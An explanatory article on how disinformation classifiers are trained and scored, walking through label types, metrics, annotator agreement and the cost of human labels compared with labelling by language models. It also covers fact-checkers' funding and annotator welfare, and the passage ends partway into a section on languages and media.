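# The cost of human labels for disinformation classifiers, and labelling partly with language models

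## What a disinformation classifier is and what it learns from

A disinformation classifier, or detector, is a program that sorts posts, articles or single claims into categories such as "false" and "not false", or "propaganda" and "not propaganda". Platforms, fact-checkers and researchers build classifiers because people cannot read everything that users publish. They usually use supervised learning, in which someone assigns a category, called a label, to each item in a collection of examples, and the program adjusts itself until its answers come close to those labels. It can then categorise items that nobody has labelled. A classifier learns whatever its labels record, and in most datasets that is something other than disinformation in the strict sense.

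In the strict sense, disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. An expert group of the European Commission tied it to deliberate public harm or to profit, and Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) used that definition to build their collection of news articles in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*. Misinformation, in the broad definition that Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, is false or misleading content regardless of intent. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues describe a narrower usage in current research, which limits "misinformation" to falsehoods that people share without meaning to deceive and adds "malinformation" for genuine information taken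 out of context to do harm. In their own study, they count any verified falsehood as misinformation and do not separate the categories, since their dataset has no labels for intent.

### One post, from collection to prediction

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring competition in automated fact-checking. It gives the post "covid vaccines just don't work on children" as a sample of how people discuss science on social media.

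Researchers first have to collect the text a classifier learns from. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) searched X about four times a day for original posts containing both "election" and "2024", under a monthly cap of 10,000 posts that later rose to 15,000. They then deleted duplicates and posts shorter than five words, which left 97,696 posts. A vaccine project would use different search words, and the seven-word post would be long enough to keep.

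Next, an annotator (a person or, more recently, a language model) reads the post alongside written definitions of the categories and picks one. The label might be "false", stored as 1.

Text must be converted to numbers before a classifier can be trained on it. In the simplest detector that Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) test in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, a ready-made word table turns each text into a list of 300 numbers. A small network multiplies these by adjustable weights and produces a score p between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 puts the text in the positive category. The training procedure then computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) if the label is 1 and −ln(1−p) if it is 0. If the vaccine post, labelled 1, scores 0.2, the penalty is 1.61; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and repeats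 this over the whole collection, for at most 300 passes in Faye and colleagues' study. Larger detectors start from a language model such as BERT, which has already processed a great deal of text, but the last stage of their training still uses labels and a loss of this kind.

The trained network can score a new post, such as "the jab does nothing for kids", without an annotator. Neither training nor scoring involves checking the claim against vaccine trials. If the annotator had labelled the original post 0 by mistake, the same arithmetic would have pushed the weights the other way.

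### What a label can record

A **truth label** records whether evidence supports a claim. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) describes FEVER, a dataset for which 50 annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and labelled them as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books" counts as refuted because Wikipedia places the character in American ones. Other datasets use other scales, so *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) converts their labels to four values: true, false, mixed and unknown.

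The wording of a claim is often not enough to tell whether it is false. Eight expert annotators working with Thibault and colleagues judged claims from 29 datasets and found that at least half were impossible to assess without searching for evidence. Some can't be assessed even with a search, such as "The senator said the earth is flat", which doesn't name the senator. A classifier given only the text must therefore rely on whatever other features correlate with the label. In TruthSeeker2023, one of the datasets, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labelled "false", and only tweets about Trump vary much in their labels. A classifier trained on this dataset could score well by detecting politicians' names.

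A **check-worthiness** label records whether a claim deserves a fact-checker's time, not whether it is true. Struß and colleagues place this decision at the start of the fact-checking process, before anyone looks for earlier fact-checks or evidence. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) separates factual claims that matter to the public from those that do not, such as a traveller's anecdote. *MultiCW* (2026) counts "A new variant of COVID-19 has been detected in Europe" as check-worthy because it bears on public health. It also describes check-worthiness as a continuum, but divides it into two classes to keep annotation consistent.

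The two labels get mixed together when researchers take their data from fact-checkers. According to *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), the American site PolitiFact picks claims that are verifiable, potentially misleading and likely to spread. Its archive is therefore a sample of suspicious claims. The study excluded the site's checks of social media posts because most of those posts had been rated fake.

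**Propaganda technique** labels describe how a text persuades. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 23 techniques, and at least two annotators mark the exact words in each article that express one. A passage with any technique counts as propagandistic, whether or not it is true. The vaccine post is a flat assertion, so it might well get no technique and count as "not propaganda" even though it is false.

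**Source reliability.** Rating publishers is much quicker than rating texts. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, assess whole outlets for this reason and because a new claim may have little evidence around it yet. Researchers often apply an outlet's rating to everything it publishes. This gives a weak label, which is cheap but inferred from a proxy and wrong in many individual cases. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) treats a linked site as low-credibility if NewsGuard, a rating organisation, scores it at 30 or below out of 100, and as mainstream if it scores above 60. Only 8.7% of posts on that network had a link, and NewsGuard scores covered 16% of those, so about one post in seventy got a rating. The vaccine post has no link, so it would not get a rating.

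A classifier trained on source labels can also learn to recognise the outlet instead of disinformation. Faye and colleagues cite an earlier detector that reached 99.7% accuracy after training on articles from a handful of propaganda sites and from established newspapers. They take this figure as a warning that the detector may not work as well on other data.

A **narrative** label records which familiar story a text supports. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann, 2026) gives the example of a tweet that accuses the United States of a "predatory world view" and praises China's neighbourly diplomacy. The tweet supports two narratives from a prepared list, one that the West is immoral and hostile and another that China is a benevolent power. A narrative has to be a full statement that a reader could accept or reject. "Climate solutions won't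 work" is a narrative, while "Climate" is a topic (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026, *From Repetition to Recognition*). The datasets compared in that paper list between 7 and 170 narratives, and the lists go out of date as new stories appear. A list of anti-vaccine narratives would probably include one that the vaccine post supports.

### Why intent rarely enters the label

Either a worried parent or a paid influence account could have written the vaccine post. Whether it is misinformation or disinformation depends on the sender, but the classifier is given only the text.

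Modzelewski and colleagues nevertheless tried to label intent. Trained annotators first decided whether an article was disinformation, and only then which of five aims it served, such as undermining trust in public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. Credible articles got no intent label, on the assumption that they have no malicious purpose. Before discussion, two annotators agreed on credibility for 85.31% of articles and on intent for 65.19%. Part of that gap arises because several aims can apply to one article, which gives two people more chances to differ. But these annotators had a supervisor with expertise in disinformation and articles averaging 963 words, which offer far more context than a short post. In Wojtczak and colleagues' study, 18 annotators answered questions about the perception and intent of posts on X, and each agreed with the panel's majority only about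 60% of the time.

Most projects therefore define disinformation by intent but use labels that don't record it. *ExTax* (2026) includes intentional design to cause harm in its definition, but trains on a yes/no label for whether the text is credible. The annotation guidelines in *PCoT* (2025) cite the European Union's definition, which includes intent, but put misinformation and disinformation into one category. *OSINT or BULLSHINT?* (2025), a study of tweets about the war in Ukraine, states in a footnote that its models cannot distinguish the two. This compromise is sensible, but the resulting classifiers assess credibility, so a flag does not prove deceit.

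### Scoring a classifier

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its answers with trusted labels on items it did not train on. If 100 of 1,000 posts are false, the prevalence, or share of false posts, is 10%.

| | Label: false | Label: not false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

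Precision is the share of flagged posts that are false, here 60 of 120, or 0.50. Recall is the share of false posts that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.55. A very low precision or recall makes F1 low too.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.90 for the classifier in the table, but a program that always answers "not false" would also get 0.90. Macro-F1 distinguishes the two. It is the plain average of the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The classifier has an F1 of 0.94 on "not false" and a macro-F1 of 0.74, while the program has F1 scores of 0.95 and 0 and a macro-F1 of 0.47. In the English part of *ProBel*, where 28% of items are propagandistic, always choosing the majority label gives a macro-F1 of 0.419, compared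 with 0.735 for Kmainasi and colleagues' trained model.

F1 for a single category can mislead when that category is the common one. Faye and colleagues report that their text-only detector had an F1 of 88.5 out of 100 when they split the articles at random, and 0 when the test articles came from outlets absent from training. The detector had probably learned nothing useful in either test, and labelled nearly every article propaganda in the first and nearly none in the second. Its accuracies were 79.45% and 20.54%, which add up to almost exactly 100%. If 79.45% of the test articles are propaganda, a program that labels them all propaganda has an F1 of 88.5, and one that labels none propaganda has an F1 of 0.

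### Measuring agreement between annotators

Trusting a set of labels requires some evidence that people can apply the categories consistently. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this when one category is rare. In Wang and colleagues' study, pairs of crowd workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a post was satire, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16.

Invented counts reproduce the effect. Two annotators read 100 posts and each marks 5 as satire, but they coincide on only 1. They disagree on 8 posts and agree on 92, so observed agreement is 0.92. If each had handed out satire labels at random at the same 5% rate, they would both have said "satire" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both "not satire" with probability 0.95 × 0.95, which makes 0.905 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

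κ = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. On "conspiracy", a more common category, Wang and colleagues' workers agreed less often (83% of the time) but had a higher kappa (0.43).

Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and for the invented counts it also comes to 0.16. Alpha varies widely with the kind of label. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), three people who sorted 200 articles into propaganda and not propaganda reached 0.83. Wang and colleagues' crowd workers averaged 0.15 when they decided whether a post was speculation. Low agreement can come from careless annotators, a vague definition or a question with no settled answer, and the coefficient alone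 does not show which is the cause.

### Training labels and gold labels

Labels are used for training and for testing, and the acceptable amount of error differs between the two. The classifier learns from the training set. The gold set is a small collection of carefully checked human labels that researchers keep out of training and use to test classifiers and annotators. Many projects also hold back a validation set, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

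FEVER has 145,449 training claims, more than half of them labelled "supported", and 19,998 test claims, with 6,666 per label. Its builders checked quality by having senior annotators review 1% of the data, measuring agreement among five annotators on 4% of claims, and revalidating 227 examples themselves. Modzelewski and colleagues used 770 articles for training, 330 for validation and 500 for testing. A supervisor labelled every article alongside the first annotator and then made a further pass, and a senior fact-checker could settle any remaining cases. They excluded articles on which nobody could reach a verdict, which makes the test cleaner but somewhat easier than real use.

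A classifier can tolerate a fair number of random labelling errors in its training set, because the correct labels on similar posts outweigh each wrong one when its weights are adjusted. Consistent errors do not cancel out this way. The FEVER team noticed that annotators who had to negate a claim mostly just inserted "not". A classifier could have learned from this to treat the word as a sign of falsehood, so the team changed the annotation screen to discourage the habit.

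Even random errors in a gold set do damage. If one gold label in twenty is wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95%, and nobody can tell from the score whether the classifier or the annotators made the errors. Thibault and colleagues warn that noise can matter more than a difference of a couple of percentage points between two methods. The size of the gold set also matters. If 5% of 1,000 gold posts are satire, recall for satire rests on 50 posts, and if the measured recall is 0.60, the true recall could easily be 0.47 or 0.73.

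Wang and colleagues' study shows how much the two sets can differ. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, labelled all 97,696 posts, and crowd workers labelled 1,000 as a check. The paper cites simulations in which 1% of a dataset is enough, provided that agreement between human coders exceeds 0.7. The workers' average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.11 for satire and 0.21 for sensationalism, so the check is less reliable for those categories than its size suggests.

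Careful human labels are slow and expensive, while a language model can label a thousand posts for a few cents to a few dollars. Which labels must come from people, and which can come from a language model?

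## What human labels cost and who supplies them

Published prices for a human label run from a few cents to about nine euros. A professional fact-check, which no annotation budget pays for, costs far more. Most of the difference is time. A project's bill follows a simple formula:

cost = (items × annotators per item × minutes per judgement × wage per minute) + training + adjudication + platform fees

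Adjudication means settling cases where annotators disagree. Annotators also work on items the project later discards, so the cost of a usable label is the total cost divided by the number of items kept.

An invented example shows how much other costs can add to the cost of reading posts. Suppose ten annotators label 1,000 posts, with three people reading each post, at one minute per reading and €15 an hour. The reading costs €750. Two hours of paid training for each annotator add €300. The annotators disagree on a fifth of the posts, and an expert paid €40 an hour takes five minutes to settle each one, which adds €667. The platform that supplies the annotators charges 20% on top of their pay, or €210. If the project then discards 100 posts as unusable, each of the remaining 900 has cost €2.14, nearly three times the 75 cents per post for reading alone.

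Real projects have overheads of this kind. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) contains 87,026 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and other annotators checked against its text and tables. The project's contractor screened 141 candidates for writing claims and 100 for verifying them. Candidates did two rounds of ten practice items, which project managers graded, and only 40% of the writers and 54% of the verifiers passed. Three managers then supervised the work. About a tenth of the verification effort, 8,474 annotations, went into measuring agreement, and these duplicates are not in the dataset.

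### AVeriTeC: about nine euros a claim

In *AVERITEC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) published a total for the harder job of reaching verdicts on real claims with evidence from the open web. They started from 8,000 English-language articles by fact-checking organisations and removed 537 duplicates and 802 that were no longer online or were behind a paywall. The remaining 6,661 went through up to five phases.

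One annotator extracted the central claim from a fact-checking article and rewrote it to make sense on its own. For example, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" needed the word "Nigeria". A second annotator broke the journalist's reasoning into questions and answered each from a web source, using a search tool that showed only pages older than the claim. This person could read the article but could not cite it, and chose a provisional verdict: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. A third annotator, who never saw the article, read only the questions and answers, gave a verdict and wrote a justification. If the two verdicts differed, two new people repeated the last two steps. If they still differed, the project dropped the claim.

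The team also dropped speculation, opinion, and claims that depended on images or video, which left 4,568 claims. It paid €40,835 for 25 annotators from the company Appen, or €8.94 per remaining claim. If each of the 8,000 articles had yielded one claim for the same total, the cost would have been €5.10 per claim.

About 27% of the surviving claims needed the repeat round, so the average claim went through roughly three and a half annotation passes. One pass therefore cost €2.50 or a little less, since the annotators also spent time on claims that the project later dropped. The published total comes without an hourly rate. If an hour cost the project €15, €8.94 paid for 36 minutes per claim, or about ten minutes per pass, which seems plausible for someone who has to read an article and search for sources.

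The sum excludes the researchers' own time, including the time they spent building the annotation platform and writing long guidelines for it. It also excludes the investigation each journalist had already done. The annotators were reconstructing a finished argument, often from documents the article linked to, which is much quicker than finding the argument.

### What the journalist's part is worth

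Schlichtkrull and colleagues mention that a fact-check can take journalists several days. Some of that is waiting for replies. But even at one working day each, the 6,661 usable articles would take one person about 30 years.

The cost in money has to be estimated from indirect evidence. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports the worldwide count of fact-checking projects kept by the Reporters' Lab at Duke University. In June 2025 the count was 443, and fact-checkers had tagged about 38,000 articles in the first five months of that year with ClaimReview, code that marks a web page as a fact-check. That is roughly 200 articles per project per year. The most common budget in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of organisations that have signed the network's code of principles, was between $100,001 and $500,000. Dividing that budget by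 200 articles gives roughly $500 to $2,400 per article.

This estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten at best. Some projects do not tag their articles, so the true output per project is higher and the cost per article lower. A few large organisations publish a great deal, so a typical small one publishes fewer than 200 articles and pays more for each. Budgets also cover other work, such as the media literacy programmes that 67.2% of the surveyed organisations run. Still, the investigation probably costs at least fifty times what AVeriTeC paid to turn it into a training example.

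*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) replaced human annotators with language models. Its programs collect published fact-checks, rewrite the claims and convert verdicts such as "half true" or "three Pinocchios" to one numerical scale. Model fees came to about $16,500 for 25,000 claims, or 66 cents each, plus some 2,900 hours of processor time on the team's own machines. On 204 claims that people also rated, the automatic and human ratings fell into the same one of three classes 97.5% of the time. The models read articles in which journalists had already explained the answer, so this agreement is evidence that they can transcribe verdicts, but not that they can reach them on their own.

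### FEVER and the price of a minute

*FEVER*'s annotators worked much faster. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) asked them for a verdict on each of 185,445 Wikipedia-based claims and the sentences that justified it. Annotators saw the introductions of the page about the claim's subject and the pages linked from it, so the evidence was often already in view. The researchers advised them to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim. At €15 an hour, that is 50 to 75 cents, about a fourteenth of AVeriTeC's price per claim. Labelling all the claims at that pace would still have taken 6,000 to 9,000 hours, not counting the time spent writing them.

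The labels were mostly accurate despite the speed. Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 of their examples and judged 91.2% correct. Only 4 had the wrong label, and most of the other faulty examples had the right label but insufficient evidence. A classifier that uses only the labels, not the evidence, would therefore face an error rate nearer 2% than 9%.

Shorter judgements cost even less. Crowd workers labelled German TikTok content for one study at a cost of about eight cents a label, which pays for about twenty seconds of work at the same assumed wage. That is enough time to read a short post and choose a category, but not to look up a vaccine trial.

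| Kind of label | Working time per label | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker's short judgement (TikTok study) | about 20 seconds (estimate) | 8 cents |
| Verdict with Wikipedia evidence (Thorne and colleagues) | 2–3 minutes (advised) | €0.50–0.75 (estimate) |
| Verdict with web evidence, following a fact-check (Schlichtkrull and colleagues) | about 36 minutes (estimate) | €8.94 |
| Journalist's own fact-check | up to several days | $500–2,400 (rough estimate) |

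The estimates in the first three rows assume €15 an hour. A lower wage would lengthen the estimated times and reduce the FEVER cost, but would not change the order of the rows.

FEVER was quick to label partly because its claims were artificial. Aly and colleagues write that detailed evidence for real-world claims can be prohibitively expensive, so researchers invent claims instead. But the habits of the people who write these claims, such as inserting "not" in FEVER, can hint at the right label. Aly and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier that saw only the wording of FEVER claims, without evidence, chose the right label about 62% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing one label. For their own dataset, they monitored the association between words and verdicts throughout the annotation. A similar classifier then reached 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing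 the most common label. This monitoring takes additional skilled labour, which is not included in any price per label.

### Agreement does not rise with the price

AVeriTeC's claims cost many times more to label than FEVER's, and its annotators agreed less. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators redo the questions, answers and verdicts for 100 claims. Randolph's kappa was 0.619, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.503, compared with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.684 for FEVER.

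The two AVeriTeC figures come from the same answers, corrected for chance in different ways. Randolph's version assumes that a guessing annotator picks each of the four verdicts equally often, so two guessers agree a quarter of the time. Working backwards, the observed agreement must have been about 0.714:

(0.714 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.619

Fleiss' version takes the chance level from how often the annotators actually used each verdict. Roughly six claims in ten were "refuted", so two people who guessed in those proportions would agree more often, about 0.425 of the time:

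(0.714 − 0.425) ÷ (1 − 0.425) = 0.503

Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer Randolph's coefficient because their labels are unbalanced, and they describe their value of 0.619 as substantial agreement. The raw agreement rate is easier to interpret. About 71 of the 100 claims got the same verdict the second time, though all of them had already passed a check in which two people independently reached the same verdict. With only 100 claims, the figure could easily have been 62 or 80.

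Much of the disagreement between annotators probably comes from their choosing different evidence. In FEVEROUS, kappa for verdicts was 0.65 overall but 0.92 for the 42% of claims where two annotators had picked identical evidence, though those may also have been the easier claims. Aly and colleagues found that in a third of disagreements over verdicts, one annotator had chosen "not enough information", a label that covers only 5% of the dataset. The other annotator had presumably found something that this one missed, and more time per claim helps with this, up to a point.

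Some disagreement comes from the rules annotators are given. Both Wikipedia projects considered the claim "Shakira is Canadian" beside a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships. Aly and colleagues thought that verdict unnatural and told annotators to ask whether the claim would mislead them, which makes it "refuted". Annotators who follow these two sets of rules correctly will give contradictory labels, and paying them more won't change that. A team that merges the two datasets would train its classifier on those contradictory labels.

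### ClaimReview, the channel for expert verdicts

Researchers can buy crowd labels on demand, but expert verdicts on real claims are mostly a by-product of journalism, which they collect through ClaimReview. Since 2015, fact-checkers have been able to add this short piece of code to an article to record the claim, the rating and the organisation responsible in machine-readable form. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses 251,326 unique claims from this source, up to August 2025.

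The collection contains few accurate claims for training a detector because, like PolitiFact's archive, it is a sample of suspicious claims. Fact-checkers rated more than 75% of the total false or misleading. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of reviews yielded a claim that was acceptable as presented, so they had language models write corrected versions of misleading claims to fill half of their benchmark. Schlichtkrull and colleagues took every claim marked true in a two-year window, but 62% of their test set was still "refuted". Developers have to get examples of ordinary, accurate posts from somewhere else, and a classifier may then learn to tell the two sources apart instead of learning to identify disinformation.

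The original post is often missing as well. Only 13.3% of the reviews that Rothermel and colleagues collected contained a link to the place where the claim appeared. The team used a language model to search the articles for more links, but they still discarded 105,000 reviews, more than half of those processed at that stage, because they could not retrieve an original. A detector for social media needs the wording people posted, and a journalist's paraphrase is a poor replacement.

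In June 2025 Google stopped giving ClaimReview articles special treatment in its search results. Until then, a search could show the claim and the fact-checker's conclusion beside the link. Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that houses the fact-checking network, reported that Google called the change a minor cleanup that affected few results, and that Google's tests had found no effect on traffic to the articles. Fact-checkers objected that nobody had consulted them. *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, cites a 2019 Google estimate of roughly 4 billion impressions a year. That estimate is compatible with the finding of no effect on traffic, because an impression only means that the text appeared on a screen.

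The change removed a display but left the data in place. Google will keep maintaining Fact Check Explorer, its search tool for fact-checks, according to beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* documentation also still covers the claim search that Schlichtkrull and colleagues used to obtain their articles. The best evidence that the data remain available is that researchers are still collecting them. Rothermel and colleagues gathered about 398,000 ClaimReview records dated up to 31 March 2026, and set aside 16% that did not come from credible fact-checkers.

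The supply of new reviews is shrinking, though. Rothermel and colleagues found that the number of published reviews rose until the first quarter of 2025 and then fell, and they list the end of ClaimReview support among the risks to their own project. In Ryan's figures, the number of tagged articles fell from about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 to 38,000 in the same months of 2025. This drop came before Google removed the search display, so money is the likelier cause, though the removal may since have weakened the incentive to add the code.

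### The finances of fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its programme of paying fact-checkers to rate posts in the United States. According to Ryan, nearly 160 projects worldwide, about a third of all those active, were taking part in the programme at the time. It continued in other countries, but organisations there could no longer count on it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected the fact-checking unit of the Australian news agency AAP to last perhaps until the end of 2026, when its Meta contract runs out.

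The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its members in February 2026 about 2025, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied. Revenue fell at 45.3% of them. Staff numbers fell at 38.3%, compared with 14.9% in 2024, and rose at 23.4%. Of the organisations, 67.2% described their finances as vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. The average share of revenue that came from Meta fell from 45.5% to 34.3%, and 56.9% of organisations relied on a single source for at least half of their income.

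Google has withdrawn money too. Full Fact (2025) announced in October that it had lost all its funding from Google and from funds that Google supports, which had come to over £1 million in a year. Part of the money had paid for AI tools for fact-checkers, so the cut affects automation as well as reporting.

So far, fewer organisations have closed than these figures might suggest. Ryan counted 437 active projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but still more than double the 2016 total. Ten projects opened during 2025 and more than thirty stopped, including the Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which had run for almost twenty years. The survey went only to organisations that still existed and belonged to the network, so it misses the worst outcomes, such as closure.

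The range of subjects checked has shrunk more. The share of surveyed organisations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year, and the share that checked historical claims fell from 59.9% to 40.1%. The share fell for every topic on the list. These figures don't measure how many articles each organisation wrote, but a team that wants recent expert verdicts on climate falsehoods, especially in a smaller language, probably has fewer to choose from than two years ago.

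Fact-checkers do not expect AI to fill the gap alone. In the same survey, 73% thought AI would play a supporting role in their work over the next three years, and the share that expected it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. More than half had already built AI tools into their routines, mostly for research and translation, and only 5.1% used none. Their most common reservations were ethical or editorial concerns (54%) and cost (48.9%), and 36.5% complained of poor support for languages other than English. Fact-checking organisations depend on their own judgement, which gives them a reason to prefer a supporting role for machines, so their answers are weak evidence about what the tools can do. They are better evidence that people will still make expert verdicts in the next few years, with some help from AI.

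### Harm to the people who label

The work also exposes staff to harassment. Among the organisations that answered the network's survey, 65% had faced harassment or threats in 2025, down from 78% the year before. Of those affected, 80.2% said the attackers had targeted individual staff members. Nearly 60% offered mental health support, while 12.4% offered no support and 44.5% had no formal policy on harassment. Ryan describes how Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo and her family after threats over an investigation.

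These figures cover harassment and the help available, not distress, and they concern journalists who publish under their own names. Paid annotators are usually anonymous and so avoid most of this harassment, but they may spend whole days reading material written to frighten or enrage. Rothermel and colleagues deliberately keep offensive and disturbing items in their collection because such items are a normal part of fact-checking, so whoever checks the labels has to look at them. The subject matter makes a large difference. Most of FEVER's annotators, who worked with sentences from Wikipedia, said they found the task engaging.

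Outsourcing makes the burden on annotators hard to see. Appen did not tell Schlichtkrull and colleagues where their 25 annotators lived, so the researchers could not judge what the pay was worth locally, or what help was available to someone who needed it. Precautions to protect annotators add to a project's costs. Ten minutes of paid rest in every hour, for example, raises the labour cost of each label by a fifth.

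## What a small label budget does to a detector, and older ways of stretching it

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a winter 2024–25 survey of 144 people who work on language technology, 138 of whom had run short of labelled data. Of those 138, 94% agreed that labelled data remains a limiting factor, and 75% said so for certain languages. Only 30% thought that AI-written training examples would solve the problem for their own tasks.

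The sample probably leans towards people who worry about labels, because the researchers personally invited 601 people who had published on active learning, a technique for reducing the number of labels needed. Europeans are also overrepresented. Still, the figure would only drop to 90% if the six people who had never lacked data had all disagreed. The survey covers language technology in general, and disinformation detection has the added difficulty that most posts contain no disinformation.

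### Rare categories

If 1% of posts are false, a team sampling at random has to label about 100,000 posts to collect 1,000 false ones. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid 8.3 cents per comment for human labels in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, which covers a related task, detecting anti-immigrant hate speech on German TikTok. At that price, 100,000 labels would cost $8,300. They would cost €50,000 to €75,000 at the pace of FEVER's annotators, and almost €900,000 at AVeriTeC's price.

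Many categories are rarer than that. In *HQP*, Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023) estimate that well below 0.1% of social media posts are propaganda, so finding 1,000 examples by random sampling would take more than a million labels. The team instead searched Twitter for likely candidates. Users often accuse a post of being propaganda in their replies, so the team looked for replies and quotes with word pairs such as "russian" and "propaganda", and retrieved the roughly 2.5 million posts they referred to. The team added 2.5 million random posts about the war in Ukraine, removed duplicates and very short posts, and drew 30,000 for people to label, favouring posts with phrases typical of propaganda, such as "nobody talks about". Annotators judged 4,610 of these (15.4%) to be propaganda, or one for every six or seven labels.

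This kind of search has two drawbacks. The collection underrepresents propaganda that nobody complained about and that uses none of the listed phrases. Scores measured on it also don't carry over to a real feed with a smaller share of propaganda. The best detector in the study had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.71 on test posts with the same 15.4% share of propaganda. For every 10,000 such posts, it finds 1,086 of the 1,537 that are propaganda and wrongly flags about 490 of the other 8,463, or 5.8%. In a feed of 100,000 posts with 100 propaganda posts, it would find 71 at the same recall. If it still flagged 5.8% of the rest, it would raise about 5,800 false alarms, and its precision would fall to about 1.2%.

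The real figure would be better, because the ordinary posts in the collection discuss the same war and are harder to tell from propaganda than holiday photos. But a team that reports only the 0.69 badly misleads readers about the workload of the people who check the flags. Newer projects use a language model to find the candidates, which can also miss some.

### New stories

A detector also becomes less useful over time. *FakeSpotter* (2026) gives two reasons. People who produce disinformation change their content in response to detection, and new events create a demand for information that new falsehoods fill. The new content doesn't resemble the examples an older detector learned from.

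In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) measured the loss on Fakeddit, a collection of over a million Reddit posts that Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) introduced in *r/Fakeddit*. The experiment repeats a 2023 study by Nataliya Stepanova and Björn Ross. Ready-made models turn each post's title and image into numbers, and a small network learns to sort the posts into two or six categories. The six include satire, manipulated content and true content. In one version, Guan drew the training and test posts at random from the whole period. In the other, all the test posts were later than the training posts.

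| Task and measure | Random test posts | Later test posts |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, accuracy | 0.886 | 0.853 |
| Two categories, macro-F1 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| Six categories, accuracy | 0.849 | 0.830 |
| Six categories, macro-F1 | 0.737 | 0.673 |

Macro-F1 fell about twice as far as accuracy with two categories and over three times as far with six, so performance dropped most on the rarer categories, which are usually the ones that matter to a disinformation project. Some of the loss comes from changes in the mix of posts rather than from new stories. Guan also trained a separate detector on each of 35 consecutive 60-day windows and tested it on all the others. The detectors did better on windows with a mix of categories similar to that of their training window, and the timeline fell into about eleven phases with fairly abrupt boundaries. A detector may therefore work well for months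 and then get worse quickly.

*Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) found a drop of this kind in detectors of false claims by Jair Bolsonaro, president of Brazil from 2019 to 2022. The study sorted the claims by month, trained detectors on earlier months and tested them on later ones. Macro-F1 fell in the second half of 2022 under every arrangement, even when the detectors trained on all previous months. Brazil held a presidential election in that half-year, and the campaign may well have brought new kinds of claims.

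Splitting the data by date can understate the problem, because some false stories circulate for years and appear in both the training and test data. *T3SVFND* (2025), a study of fake news in short videos, also tried a stricter split in which no event appears in both sets. Its detector scored lower on that split than on the split by date.

The obvious remedy is to label again, and Maarouf and colleagues recommend repeating the labelling and training regularly. Their 30,000 posts needed two judgements each. If a judgement takes 20 seconds, each repetition costs about $3,800 in wages at the $11.40 an hour they paid, before platform fees and tie-breaks. A large project can afford this every year, but a volunteer group that monitors several topics probably can't. Language models also become outdated, because their training data end at some date.

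### Languages, images and video

Each new language, topic or medium needs its own labels, and most have few. Faye and colleagues used a collection of 12,427 propaganda articles in nine languages, but the matching collection of reliable articles covers only English and French. They trained only on English because the ready-made tools for genre and persuasion techniques work better in that language. This left about three quarters of the propaganda articles unused.

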